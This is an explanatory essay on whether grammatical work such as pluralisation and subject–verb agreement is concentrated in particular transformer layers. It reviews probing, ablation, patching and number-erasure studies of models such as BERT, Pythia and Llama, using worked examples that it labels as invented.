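# Why grammatical processing such as pluralisation may be concentrated in particular layers of a transformer

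## Tokens, layers and what it means for a layer to handle plurals

A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Nobody assigns tasks to particular layers, so any division of labour between them develops during training. When researchers measure grammatical work, such as putting a noun in the plural or choosing "are" over "is", a few layers often account for much of the effect they find. This raises the questions of why training would concentrate such work in particular layers, and how much of the apparent concentration comes from the way people measure it.

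Much of the evidence comes from subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to match "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews experiments based on such sentences. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues tested an older type of network, whose word predictions fell well below chance when four misleading nouns stood between subject and verb. BERT, an early transformer, later handled the same test almost without error. So transformers can do agreement, at least in sentences like these, but it is harder to find out which layers do it. Even stating that question precisely requires some technical concepts.

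### From text to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every word that might follow. They then clarify that the model works on tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. Most common English words are single tokens, while longer or rarer words are often split. GPT-3, as Millière notes, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". "The keys to the cabinet" has five tokens, numbered here from zero: The (0), keys (1), to (2), the (3), cabinet (4).

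The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The list had 512 entries in the original 2017 transformer and has 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. "Keys" gets the same embedding in every sentence, and a separate calculation encodes the token's position in the sequence. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe every component of every layer as reading its input from this stream and adding its output back to it.

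Within a layer, the attention heads run first. A head working at position 4 computes a query vector from the stream there and takes its dot product with a key vector from each position up to and including 4 ("key" here is unrelated to the word "keys" in the example). The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of another set of vectors, called values, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position 4. If the head puts most of its weight on position 1, the vector it adds at "cabinet" is computed mostly from the stream at "keys". Heads are the only components that move information between positions. Large models have thousands of them; GPT-3, for example, has 96 in each of its 96 layers.

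The MLP, or feed-forward part, comes next and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then passes each number through a nonlinear function, which in the textbook version sets negative values to zero. A second matrix converts the list back to a vector of the original length. The MLP's weights are the same at every position within a layer but differ between layers. A rescaling step called layer normalisation precedes each part.

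Because every part adds and none replaces, the state at a position is a running total. After layer $\ell$, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, it is the starting embedding plus everything that earlier components have written:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a^{(k)}$ is what the heads of layer $k$ added and $m^{(k)}$ is what its MLP added.

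After the last layer the model multiplies the state at position 4 by an unembedding matrix. This yields one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, among which "are" should come out well ahead of "is". The odd thing is where this happens. The position that has to produce "are" is the position of "cabinet", and its vector starts out as the embedding of a singular noun. Jurafsky and Martin describe the general drift: in the early layers the stream represents the current token, and near the top it usually represents the following one. Somewhere on the way the plural of "keys" has to get in, and by construction only an attention head can bring it. (BERT is a little different. Its heads look in both directions and it fills in a blanked-out word, so the prediction position is the blank itself.)

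### Three jobs under one name

According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a mechanism for agreement must at least recognise the subject's number, store it, transport it to the prediction position, and license the matching word form there. "Pluralisation" can mean any of these steps, so we learn very little from a claim that layer 5 handles plurals unless we know which step is meant.

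In the running example, recognising happens at position 1, where the stream has to mark "keys" as plural. Carrying happens when a head at "cabinet" attends back to "keys" and copies that information to position 4. Choosing also happens at position 4, where later components have to raise the score of "are" relative to "is". A head can copy only what earlier layers have already put into the stream, so one would expect recognising to happen in the early layers, carrying in later ones and choosing near the top. That order isn't strictly necessary, because a model could instead copy the identity of "keys" to position 4 and determine its number there.

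Producing a plural noun involves different steps from verb agreement. After "The cabinet has two", the model should prefer "keys" to "key". It makes this prediction at the position of "two", the word that requires the plural, so it doesn't need to carry number information forward from an earlier position, as it would after "two small brass". The noun's stem depends on the meaning of the sentence and its ending depends on the numeral, so "keys" competes with "shelves" and "drawers" as well as "key". Agreement is a simpler choice between two forms of one verb. There is no reason to assume that the same layers handle both.

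People also describe the important layers as "token-dependent", which can mean two things. The first is that which layers matter depends on the position in the sentence. Disturbing layer 3 at "keys" might flip the verb while the same disturbance at "to" does nothing, and at "cabinet" a much later layer might matter. BERT behaves somewhat like this, according to work by Hao and Linzen that Millière cites. The number that governs the verb is encoded mainly at the subject in early layers and at the verb in late ones. The second is that which layers matter depends on the word being predicted. Predicting "are" after "cabinet" depends on number, whereas predicting "table" after "on the" depends on where people leave keys, and the two predictions may rely on different layers. An experiment that switches a layer off at every position at once can provide evidence for or against the second claim, but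 not the first.

### One token or several

Tokenisers often store common plurals such as "cats" and "keys" as single tokens. The embedding of such a word can already encode number before layer 1, so recognising the plural amounts to a lookup. This isn't always enough, because "sheep" has the same form in the singular and plural, and "keys" is a verb in "she keys in the code". A tokeniser may split a rarer plural into several pieces. In a left-to-right model, only the last piece can attend to all the others, and attention has to combine the pieces before the model can treat them as one plural noun.

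Whether and where the tokeniser split a plural noun made little difference to article agreement in BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. In *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement*, Arnett, Rivière and colleagues (2024) sorted plural nouns into 1,247 that the vocabulary holds as single tokens ("mujeres", women), 508 that the tokeniser splits at the plural ending ("naranja" + "s", oranges) and 627 that it splits somewhere else ("neuro" + "nas", neurons). The single-token plurals were the more frequent words. The researchers then masked the article in front of each noun and checked whether BETO gave the plural article a higher probability than the singular one. It did so for 98% of the single-token plurals, 97% of those split at the ending and 98% of the rest.

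They then forced splits that were absent from BETO's training, such as "mujer" + "es" in place of the tokeniser's "mujeres". Accuracy dropped only to 97% on the single-token nouns and from 98% to 96% on the awkwardly split ones, though the model's preference for the plural article weakened. Scores this close to the ceiling left little room for a difference to show.

Arnett and colleagues also compared the plurals' internal representations. They averaged each noun's vectors over the top four of BETO's twelve layers and looked for the direction that best separates singular nouns from single-token plurals. Every kind of plural landed in the same region along that direction, although other directions still separated one kind from another. They did not test whether BETO uses the direction when it picks an article. Averaging over the top four layers also hides where in the stack BETO combined the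 pieces of "neuronas", which matters for whether plural processing is concentrated. A model might need several layers to combine the pieces of a split plural but none to recognise a single-token one. Yao and colleagues, like many who study agreement, use only single-token nouns. This keeps their sentence pairs clean, but it may make recognition seem to happen earlier and take less computation than it does across the vocabulary.

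### Reading a layer and interfering with it

The older way to find out what a layer contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as singular or plural from the layer's vectors. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the vector at the noun's position after, say, layer 5, and labels each vector "singular" or "plural". The researcher then trains the probe on most of the vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows how accurately a probe can predict grammatical number from each one.

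Millière describes two ways such a profile can mislead. The first is that the probe may have learned the task itself. A powerful classifier can memorise which nouns are plural, and its accuracy then reflects its training labels more than anything the model computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting its accuracy on those from the accuracy on real labels. They call the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 60% on random ones (invented figures) has a selectivity of 35 points. If the random-label score were 90%, selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 95% would be very weak evidence about the model.

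The other danger is that the information is present but the model doesn't use it at that point. Suppose the embedding of "keys" contains a plural mark and no later component cancels it. Because each layer adds to a running total, a probe will find the mark after layers 1, 6 and 12, even if layers 2 to 12 never use or change it. In the extreme case, once the heads of the last layer have run, nothing at position 1 can reach position 4. A probe may still detect "plural" in the final state at "keys" with perfect accuracy, but no change to that state could alter the probability of "are" after "cabinet". Millière also points to experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted grammatical information from a model's activations and found that a property a probe detects well does not always matter much to the predictions.

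To learn which information a model uses, one has to intervene in its computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. Jurafsky and Martin trace the term to medicine, where removing the supposed cause of an effect should make the effect disappear. In the formula above, skipping layer $k$ means deleting $a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}$ from the sum. One can also set a single head or neuron to zero, or replace its activation with the average over a set of sentences, as Yao and colleagues do. This last method, mean ablation, is less disruptive than zeroing because it removes what was specific to the current sentence but still gives later layers roughly the kind of input they usually receive.

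However, ablation can also damage a model's behaviour in general. When Yao and colleagues ablated the first MLP at the subject's position, it severely disrupted all of the model's behaviour, and they excluded that MLP from the components they went on to study. They suspect that it creates the number feature. They may well be right, but removing a component that the whole model depends on will impair plurals, tense and place names alike, so ablation alone cannot show whether the component has a specific role in any of them.

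Patching is more selective. It needs two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher records a component's activation on the plural input, inserts it while the model processes the singular one, and checks whether the prediction moves from "is" towards "are". Because both activations come from ordinary, nearly identical text, patching is much less likely than ablation to disrupt the model's processing in general.

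Yao and colleagues score both interventions with an agreement gap, which is the log probability of the form that fits the original sentence minus that of the other form, averaged over many pairs. For "The key to the cabinet", the gap is log p(is) − log p(are), which should be positive. If a head carries number information, ablating it should move the gap towards zero, because the model loses information it uses to choose between the forms. Patching the head from the plural sentence should make the gap negative.

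### How much one layer matters

For whole layers a simpler score will do. During training, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $L(t)$ for the loss on token $t$ in the intact model and $L_{-\ell}(t)$ for the loss when layer $\ell$ is missing. The effect of the layer on the token is the difference:

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = L_{-\ell}(t) - L(t)$$

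A positive value means the prediction gets worse without the layer, and a negative value means it improves. The token $t$ is the predicted token, "are" in the example. Removing the layer only at position 1 gives a narrower version of the score, which measures the layer's effect at that position.

A change in the loss on a plural verb does not show whether a layer affects grammatical number or only how strongly the model expects that kind of verb. In an invented example, the intact model gives "are" a probability of 0.40 and "is" 0.02, and removing a layer halves both, to 0.20 and 0.01. The loss on "are" rises by 0.69 (using natural logarithms), but "are" is still twenty times as likely as "is". The layer helped the model to expect a verb of this sort but contributed nothing to the choice between singular and plural. A large $\Delta_\ell$ on a plural verb therefore needs a second measurement,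 such as the agreement gap, to show that the effect is grammatical.

With an effect for every layer, concentration is the largest of them as a share of the total:

$$C(t) = \frac{\max_\ell \Delta_\ell(t)}{\sum_\ell \left|\Delta_\ell(t)\right|}$$

In a made-up model with four layers, the effects on one token are 0.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.3. They sum to 3.0 and the largest is 2.4, so concentration is 80%. On another token the effects are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The sum is again 3.0, but the largest effect is only 0.8, so concentration is 27%. Four equal effects would give the minimum of 25%, so the second token's effects are spread almost evenly. The minimum is lower in models with more layers. In a 16-layer model an even spread gives about 6%, so 27% would be a marked peak there, and comparisons between models of different depth have to allow for this.

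Averaging can also hide a peak. Suppose a third token has effects of 0.1, 2.4, 0.2 and 0.3, a peak as sharp as the first token's but one layer lower. Averaging this profile with the first token's gives 0.1, 1.3, 1.3 and 0.3, with a concentration of 43%, although each token's own concentration is 80%. If different predicted words rely on different layers, a profile averaged over a whole text will look flatter than the profile of any word in it.

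The most serious weakness comes from removing one layer at a time, which can hide the effect of layers that write the same signal. Suppose layers 2 and 3 of the four-layer model each write a plural signal of strength 1 at the prediction position, and a neuron in layer 4 raises the score of "are" by a fixed amount whenever the total signal is at least 1. With both layers in place, the signal is 2 and the neuron fires. Removing either layer alone leaves a signal of 1, so the neuron still fires and the measured effect is exactly zero. Removing both reduces the signal to 0, so the neuron doesn't fire and the loss rises by, say, 2.4.

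Removing layer 4 also removes the neuron, so that layer's own effect is 2.4 as well. If layer 1 has an effect of 0.1, the four effects are 0.1, 0, 0 and 2.4, and the formula gives a concentration of 96% in layer 4. This result doesn't show that two other layers supply the signal the verb depends on. Real models do have parallel routes. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found a second, weaker head that carries number alongside the main one. Testing whether a parallel route can replace the main one, at the level of whole layers, requires removing layers in combination. A 16-layer model has 120 possible pairs, and larger groups add many more combinations.

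## Probing 25 models for inflection, layer by layer

The first studies of where a transformer holds grammatical information used probing, and most of them examined BERT. In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) found surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the top layers. They also found that BERT needs deeper layers to track agreement when the subject is far from its verb.

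Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported a similar order. Parts of speech became readable first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these steps in roughly that sequence, hence "pipeline". To place a task in the stack, they trained one probe on the embeddings alone, another on the embeddings plus layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If $g_\ell$ is the improvement in the score when layer $\ell$ joins the input, the task's "expected layer" is

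$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, g_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} g_\ell}$$

The expected layer is an average, so it cannot distinguish processing concentrated in one layer from processing spread across several. It is 6 for a task that makes all its gains at layer 6, and also for a task that makes half at layer 2 and half at layer 10. It also leaves out whatever a probe can already read from the embeddings, which was enough to get 89% of part-of-speech tags correct before layer 1.

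Tenney and colleagues' second measure was how much weight a probe with access to every layer learned to give each one. Both measures ranked the tasks in the same order and found syntactic information concentrated in fewer layers than semantic information. But for many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The layers identified therefore depended on the measure, even within one study of one model.

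This early work covered inflection only briefly. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) compared groupings of BERT's vectors with groups of words that share a suffix. The match was closest in the lower-middle layers and weaker in the layers above. In *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT and knew of none that had looked for morphological information in its attention heads.

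### Inflection at every depth

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, revisited the question with newer models and focused on inflection. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They tested 19 of the models on English. They gave each model a whole sentence and saved the residual stream at the target word after every layer. If the tokeniser split the word, they used its last token.

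They then trained probes to predict each word's identity, meaning its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection. In English, inflection had eight categories: singular and plural for nouns, three forms for verbs and three for adjectives. For each task they used a linear probe, which scores every category with a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and a small MLP probe with 64 neurons, which can also pick up combinations of entries.

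Across the English models, the linear probes identified inflection with about 90% to 98% accuracy at every depth, from the embeddings to the last layer. Plurals were the easiest category, with accuracy averaging 97% to 99% across layers in each of the 14 models for which Li and Subramani give a breakdown. Accuracy was much lower for comparatives and superlatives, which are rare in the data.

Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form less accurately in deeper layers. Their accuracy fell from 86% at the embeddings to 51% at the top of BERT-base, and from 86% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain which word forms can appear, and move away from the identity of the current word as context becomes more important. They also note that the difference may reflect how hard the two tasks are, since the English data contain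 7,848 dictionary forms but only eight inflectional categories.

The inflection curve has a slight hump. In all 19 English models, accuracy is higher a quarter of the way up than at the embeddings, then a little lower at the top. In Llama, the error rate drops from 8.8% to 2.9% over the first quarter of the stack and then hardly changes until the last layers. Some of this gain probably comes from words like "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model can classify them only from context. The eight categories mix nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the gain may have little to do with grammatical number.

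### Selectivity and the fading of word identity

To check for memorising, Li and Subramani used Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, computed separately for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{random}}$$

They gave each word form one random label and used it in every sentence where the word occurs. "Keys" might be labelled "past tense", and "doors" might be labelled "superlative". A probe can get these labels right on new sentences only if the vector still distinguishes "keys" from "doors".

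Li and Subramani summarise selectivity for inflection as 0.4 to 0.6 (40 to 60 points), which would mean that the probes do far more than memorise. That range holds for most layers, but at the embeddings the English linear probes have a selectivity of only 2 to 35 points. The table shows the figures for Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of the model in which Yao and colleagues studied agreement. The random-label row is the accuracy on the real labels minus the selectivity.

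| Pythia-6.9B, linear probes | Embeddings | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, real labels (%) | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Inflection, random labels (%) | 92.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
| Selectivity (points) | 1.7 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 48.4 |
| Word identity (%) | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |

Pythia's selectivity is 94.2 − 92.5 = 1.7 at the embeddings and 95.3 − 46.9 = 48.4 at the last layer. Real accuracy rises by only about one point, so nearly all of the increase comes from the fall in random-label accuracy. That accuracy falls because memorising stops working as individual words become harder to tell apart. A plot of selectivity alone could therefore wrongly suggest that Pythia builds up its knowledge of inflection over the whole stack. The higher selectivity in late layers is good evidence that the vectors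 there encode "plural" as a category that many words share, but not that those layers do more to process plurals.

The training history supports this reading. Li and Subramani probed copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, and inflection accuracy was high even in the earliest copy, saved after a single step. A model has learned practically nothing about English after one step, so the probes on that copy must have relied on telling tokens apart. Selectivity, by contrast, rose quickly over the first few copies and then levelled off. By that measure, the model learns the shared category early in training.

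The MLP probes were usually slightly more accurate than the linear probes on English inflection, but less selective. On BERT-base's embeddings, they scored less than one point higher than the linear probes did on the real labels and about 22 points higher on random labels, so most of their extra capacity went into memorising.

### Turkish, and words in pieces

The probes predict inflection less accurately in Turkish, mostly between 80% and 90%. Li and Subramani write that accuracy on word identity falls from 95% to 25%, the steepest drop of the six languages. Their detailed results show a smaller drop for the linear probes, which still identify 61% to 80% of words at the last layer. The MLP probes end between 23% and 44%.

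The small size of the Turkish data set may explain part of this. It has 20,881 words in 11,680 different forms, so a typical form occurs once or twice, whereas English has about the same number of forms in 54,816 words. Li and Subramani found that accuracy depended most on word frequency in Turkish. Turkish also stacks its suffixes, so the plural "-ler" sits in the middle of "evlerimizde" ("in our houses"). If the word is split into pieces, a probe on the last piece may start with only the ending for "in".

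Russian shows how splitting words into pieces affects the early layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a multilingual model, the linear probe identifies 32% of Russian words at the embeddings and 90% a quarter of the way up. Its accuracy on inflection starts at 85% and rises to 97%. Word identity probably starts lower because the last piece of a Russian word often contains the grammatical ending but not the stem, which attention has to bring in from the earlier pieces. In a small model trained only on Russian, with a tokeniser made for the language, the probe already identifies 90% of words at the embeddings. The multilingual model's improvement is the study's clearest case of early layers doing something the embeddings had not already done, and it concerns the stem more than the ending.

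Accuracy on plurals also depends on how a language marks them. German probes average 88% to 92% on plurals, noticeably below the English ones, perhaps because many German nouns have the same singular and plural form ("Lehrer" means both "teacher" and "teachers"). Chinese rarely marks number on nouns. The Chinese test set had three plurals, and the linear probes got them wrong more often than right, despite an overall accuracy of around 90% to 96%.

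### Steering the probe

Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection inside the model. For each category, they averaged the vectors of all words in it, subtracted a scaled average of the other categories, and added the result to the vectors of 1,000 test words. In most models this changed the predicted inflection 98% to 100% of the time, at every depth.

Li and Subramani, however, tested only the probe's prediction. They edited the vector at a given layer and used their linear classifier to label it, but did not run the edited vector through the remaining layers to see whether the model now preferred "are" to "is". A linear probe scores categories by weighted sums, so a large enough push from the average singular towards the average plural will almost inevitably change its label. They acknowledge this limitation. The test shows that inflectional categories differ along consistent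 directions, but not whether any later layer responds to those directions. Experiments that change number inside BERT and then look at its choice of verb address that question directly.

In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation between vectors, because a few entries become very large (up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama). Probes can detect inflection in these layers just as well as elsewhere, so a layer can hold a clearly detectable plural signal that makes up only a tiny part of its state. According to the paper's abstract, models with this compression are harder to steer in the affected layers. In the detailed results, however, the only model with a marked drop in steering is DeBERTa-v3-large, which compresses gradually.

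### Why reviews keep finding the middle layers

A nearly flat curve seems to conflict with the wider literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Fifty-six of them reported where probes worked best, most commonly in the middle layers.

Part of the conflict disappears if we consider how much better the best layer was than the others. In Li and Subramani's results for BERT-base, accuracy on inflection at five depths, from bottom to top, is 93%, 97%, 98%, 97% and 95%. If we count only best layers, this result favours the middle, although the worst of the five depths is only about four points behind. Graichen and colleagues similarly note that studies typically describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming that other layers lack it. They add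 that researchers don't agree on where "middle" ends and "upper" begins.

The sample is also lopsided. BERT and its variants supply 58% of the results in the review's database, and 69% of the articles deal only with English. The review also found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between grammatical phenomena. In behavioural tests, however, models do much worse on some phenomena than on others. If probes succeed about equally on what a model does well and what it does badly, their success is a poor guide to what the model can use.

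### Relations between words

The rest of the conflict arises because researchers probed different properties. Most of the work in the review concerns syntax, which involves relations between words, whereas Li and Subramani studied the form of individual words.

In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) probed for whether a whole sentence is grammatical. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 tasks with 1,000 sentence pairs each, in which a small change makes one sentence of the pair ungrammatical ("These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla"). They ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and trained a classifier on each layer's last-token vector to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To focus on what the transformer contributes, they dropped 26 tasks that a classifier could largely solve from averaged, context-free word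 vectors.

On the other 41 tasks, the classifiers improved gradually over about the first third of the stack and then declined slightly. He and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the score reached 99% of its maximum. On average this took about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for morphology and 20 for phenomena where syntax and meaning interact. Sentences with more deeply nested structure for their length needed more layers (correlation 0.58).

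"Morphology" in BLiMP mostly means agreement: between subject and verb, determiner and noun ("that chair", not "that chairs"), or a pronoun and the noun it refers to. These are relations between words, even though they show up in word endings, so finding morphology after syntax doesn't necessarily contradict the pipeline picture. For example, a classifier at "Kayla" can separate the casserole sentences only if evidence of a mismatch between an earlier noun and verb has already reached the end of the sentence.

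Checking whether a subject and verb agree also takes more computation than marking each word as singular or plural. Suppose the vector contained one value for the subject and another for the verb, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The grammatical combinations are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the ungrammatical ones are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No weighted sum of the two values puts both grammatical combinations on one side of a threshold and both ungrammatical ones on the other. A linear classifier can get all four right only if the model has already combined the values nonlinearly, for instance by multiplying them. A linear classifier could therefore read grammatical number at both words from layer 1 but be unable to read grammaticality for another ten layers.

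In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) modelled what ordinary vectors look like at each layer and measured how far those of an odd sentence departed from them, without training a classifier on labelled errors. Grammatical anomalies stood out at earlier layers than anomalies of meaning or common sense. This agrees with the later position of the mixed syntax-and-meaning tasks in GPT-2 XL, even though the two methods have different weaknesses.

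*Derivational Probing* (2025) traced how BERT builds a sentence's structure across its layers. It used a structural probe, a linear map trained so that the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. On 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, split between training and testing, it compared local structure, such as the links inside a subject phrase, with global structure, the links from the main verb to its direct dependents. Local structure formed first by the expected-layer measure. In a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet", that would mean BERT relates "the" to "cabinet" before it relates "keys" to the main verb.

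The layer at which BERT formed a sentence's global structure seemed to matter for agreement. The researchers gave BERT 1,000 sentence pairs with a second noun between subject and verb, like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, BERT-base tended to form the global structure too early and BERT-large too late. The researchers propose an optimal range of layers for this step, but the evidence is only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, which deviate in opposite directions, and nobody altered the timing to see whether errors followed. In GPT-2, local and global structure formed at about the same depth, so the bottom-up order may be specific to BERT and similar models.

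### What a probe can show about concentration

These results are compatible, because a word's own grammatical number is available almost at once, while linking words and judging grammaticality require information from several positions. The suffix groupings that peak in BERT's lower layers are also consistent with inflection staying readable up to the top layer, because they depend on how BERT's vectors group together overall, whereas a trained probe can find a plural mark however little it contributes to the grouping.

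Probing the noun itself therefore gives little support to the idea that plural information is concentrated in particular layers, and just as little to the idea that plural processing is spread evenly across them. A plural mark that persists from the embedding would produce the same flat curve even if only one attention head ever used it.

The change in a probe's accuracy from one layer to the next is more informative than its accuracy at any single layer. If a probe fails at one layer and succeeds at the next, the second layer must have brought the information in or made it easier to read. Common English plurals show hardly any such change, because a probe can already identify them from the embedding. A more promising place to probe is the word from which the model predicts the verb, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". The embedding of "cabinet" contains nothing about "keys",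 so a probe there for the subject's number would have to start near chance, and a sharp rise at one layer would show where the number arrived. Li and Subramani probed each word for its own inflection, and He and colleagues probed the end of the sentence for grammaticality, so neither study shows where this happens. Even a sharp rise would not show whether the model uses the number to choose "are".

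## Erasing and flipping grammatical number inside BERT

One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in the last layer of BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). A probe could tell from a word's vector whether the word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting that information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. Deleting information about parts of speech cut prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%.

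Researchers then applied the idea to grammatical number at every layer of BERT. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased number from the model's vectors, and in 2023, Hao and Linzen switched it between singular and plural.

### Erasing number at the noun and at the verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries. They blanked out the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. For example, in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go".

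To erase number at the subject noun after, say, layer 3, they first trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural nouns at that layer. The probe's weights form a vector $\theta$, which points in the direction along which the two groups differ. They then removed whatever part of the noun's vector $r$ lies along that direction:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta^\top r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

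In a made-up example with two-entry vectors, $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $r = (2, 1)$. Their dot product is 2, so the formula subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ from $r$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of this new vector with $\theta$ is zero, so the new vector gives this probe no information.

After one probe's direction is removed, another probe might still recover number, because number can show up along several directions. Lasri and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. For nouns this took between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer. They then ran BERT on test sentences, removed all of these directions from the noun's vector after layer 3, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured agreement again. They did the same at the blank, using probes trained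 on vectors from that position.

The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy each erasure cost. Layer 0 is the embedding.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the noun | 32 | 32 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the blank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

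These are large effects. Without any information about number, BERT could still get more than half the sentences right by always choosing the more common form, so accuracy could not have dropped by more than 50 points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 6 points at the noun's embedding, 3 at the blank's, and no more than 1 anywhere else.

Erasing number at the noun impairs verb agreement in the lower and middle layers, while erasing it at the blank does so only near the top. Probes alone would not have shown this, because they can recover the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including layers 9 to 12, where erasing it doesn't affect the verb. At the blank, probes find no number information in the embedding, as expected, but they can recover nearly all of it by the middle layers. Yet erasing number at the blank does no harm before layer 9, presumably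 because attention heads in later layers bring it in again.

Lasri and colleagues conclude that number moves from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, though they acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify the exact layers. Erasing number at the noun lowers performance by a nearly constant amount up to layer 5. The drop then shrinks from 29 points to 4 by layer 8, so BERT loses most of its dependence on the noun's own vector within about three layers.

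### Passing number through other words

At layer 8, erasing grammatical number at the noun lowers performance by 4 points, while erasing it at the blank doesn't lower it at all. BERT's prediction still depends on number at this layer, so either each position can make up for the loss of the other or some other word holds a copy.

To see which route the information takes, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the noun by setting its attention weights to zero in every head of a layer. Blocking it in any single layer had practically no effect. When they stopped only the blank from attending to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points, and blocking only layers 6 to 10 produced nearly the whole drop. Stopping every token from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8.

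Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb indirectly. In "The boy that holds the keys", the token "that" might pick up the singular from "boy" in one layer, and the blank might pick it up from "that" a few layers later. Some of the 40 points may have another cause, because this block also hides the noun's meaning from the rest of the sentence.

The single-layer results illustrate the problem with removing one layer at a time. The transfer is essential to agreement but does not depend on any single layer.

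Agreement can take a more direct path. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on artificial sentences in which the subject was the only cue to the verb's number. In three of four training runs from different random starting points, cutting the second layer's attention link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. BERT has more opportunities to develop parallel routes because it has many more heads and layers, and ordinary English often repeats a subject's number elsewhere in the sentence.

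### Separate directions for nouns and verbs

Lasri and colleagues also compared the directions their probes had found for nouns and verbs, to see whether BERT marks number in the same way on both. In the first six layers the two directions were roughly opposite. In later layers they were mostly at right angles, so moving a vector along one doesn't change its position along the other. The early opposition may come from words that belong to both classes, such as "hit", which is singular as a noun but plural as a verb.

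They tested this by erasing the wrong directions from each vector. Removing the verb directions from the noun's vector did not hurt agreement, and neither did removing the noun directions from the blank's vector. So as the information that "keys" is plural moves to the verb, heads or MLPs must convert it into the form that later layers use to choose between "is" and "are".

This complicates the search for a single plural layer. A researcher who finds a plural direction on nouns and looks for the same direction at the verb could wrongly conclude that number information never reaches the verb.
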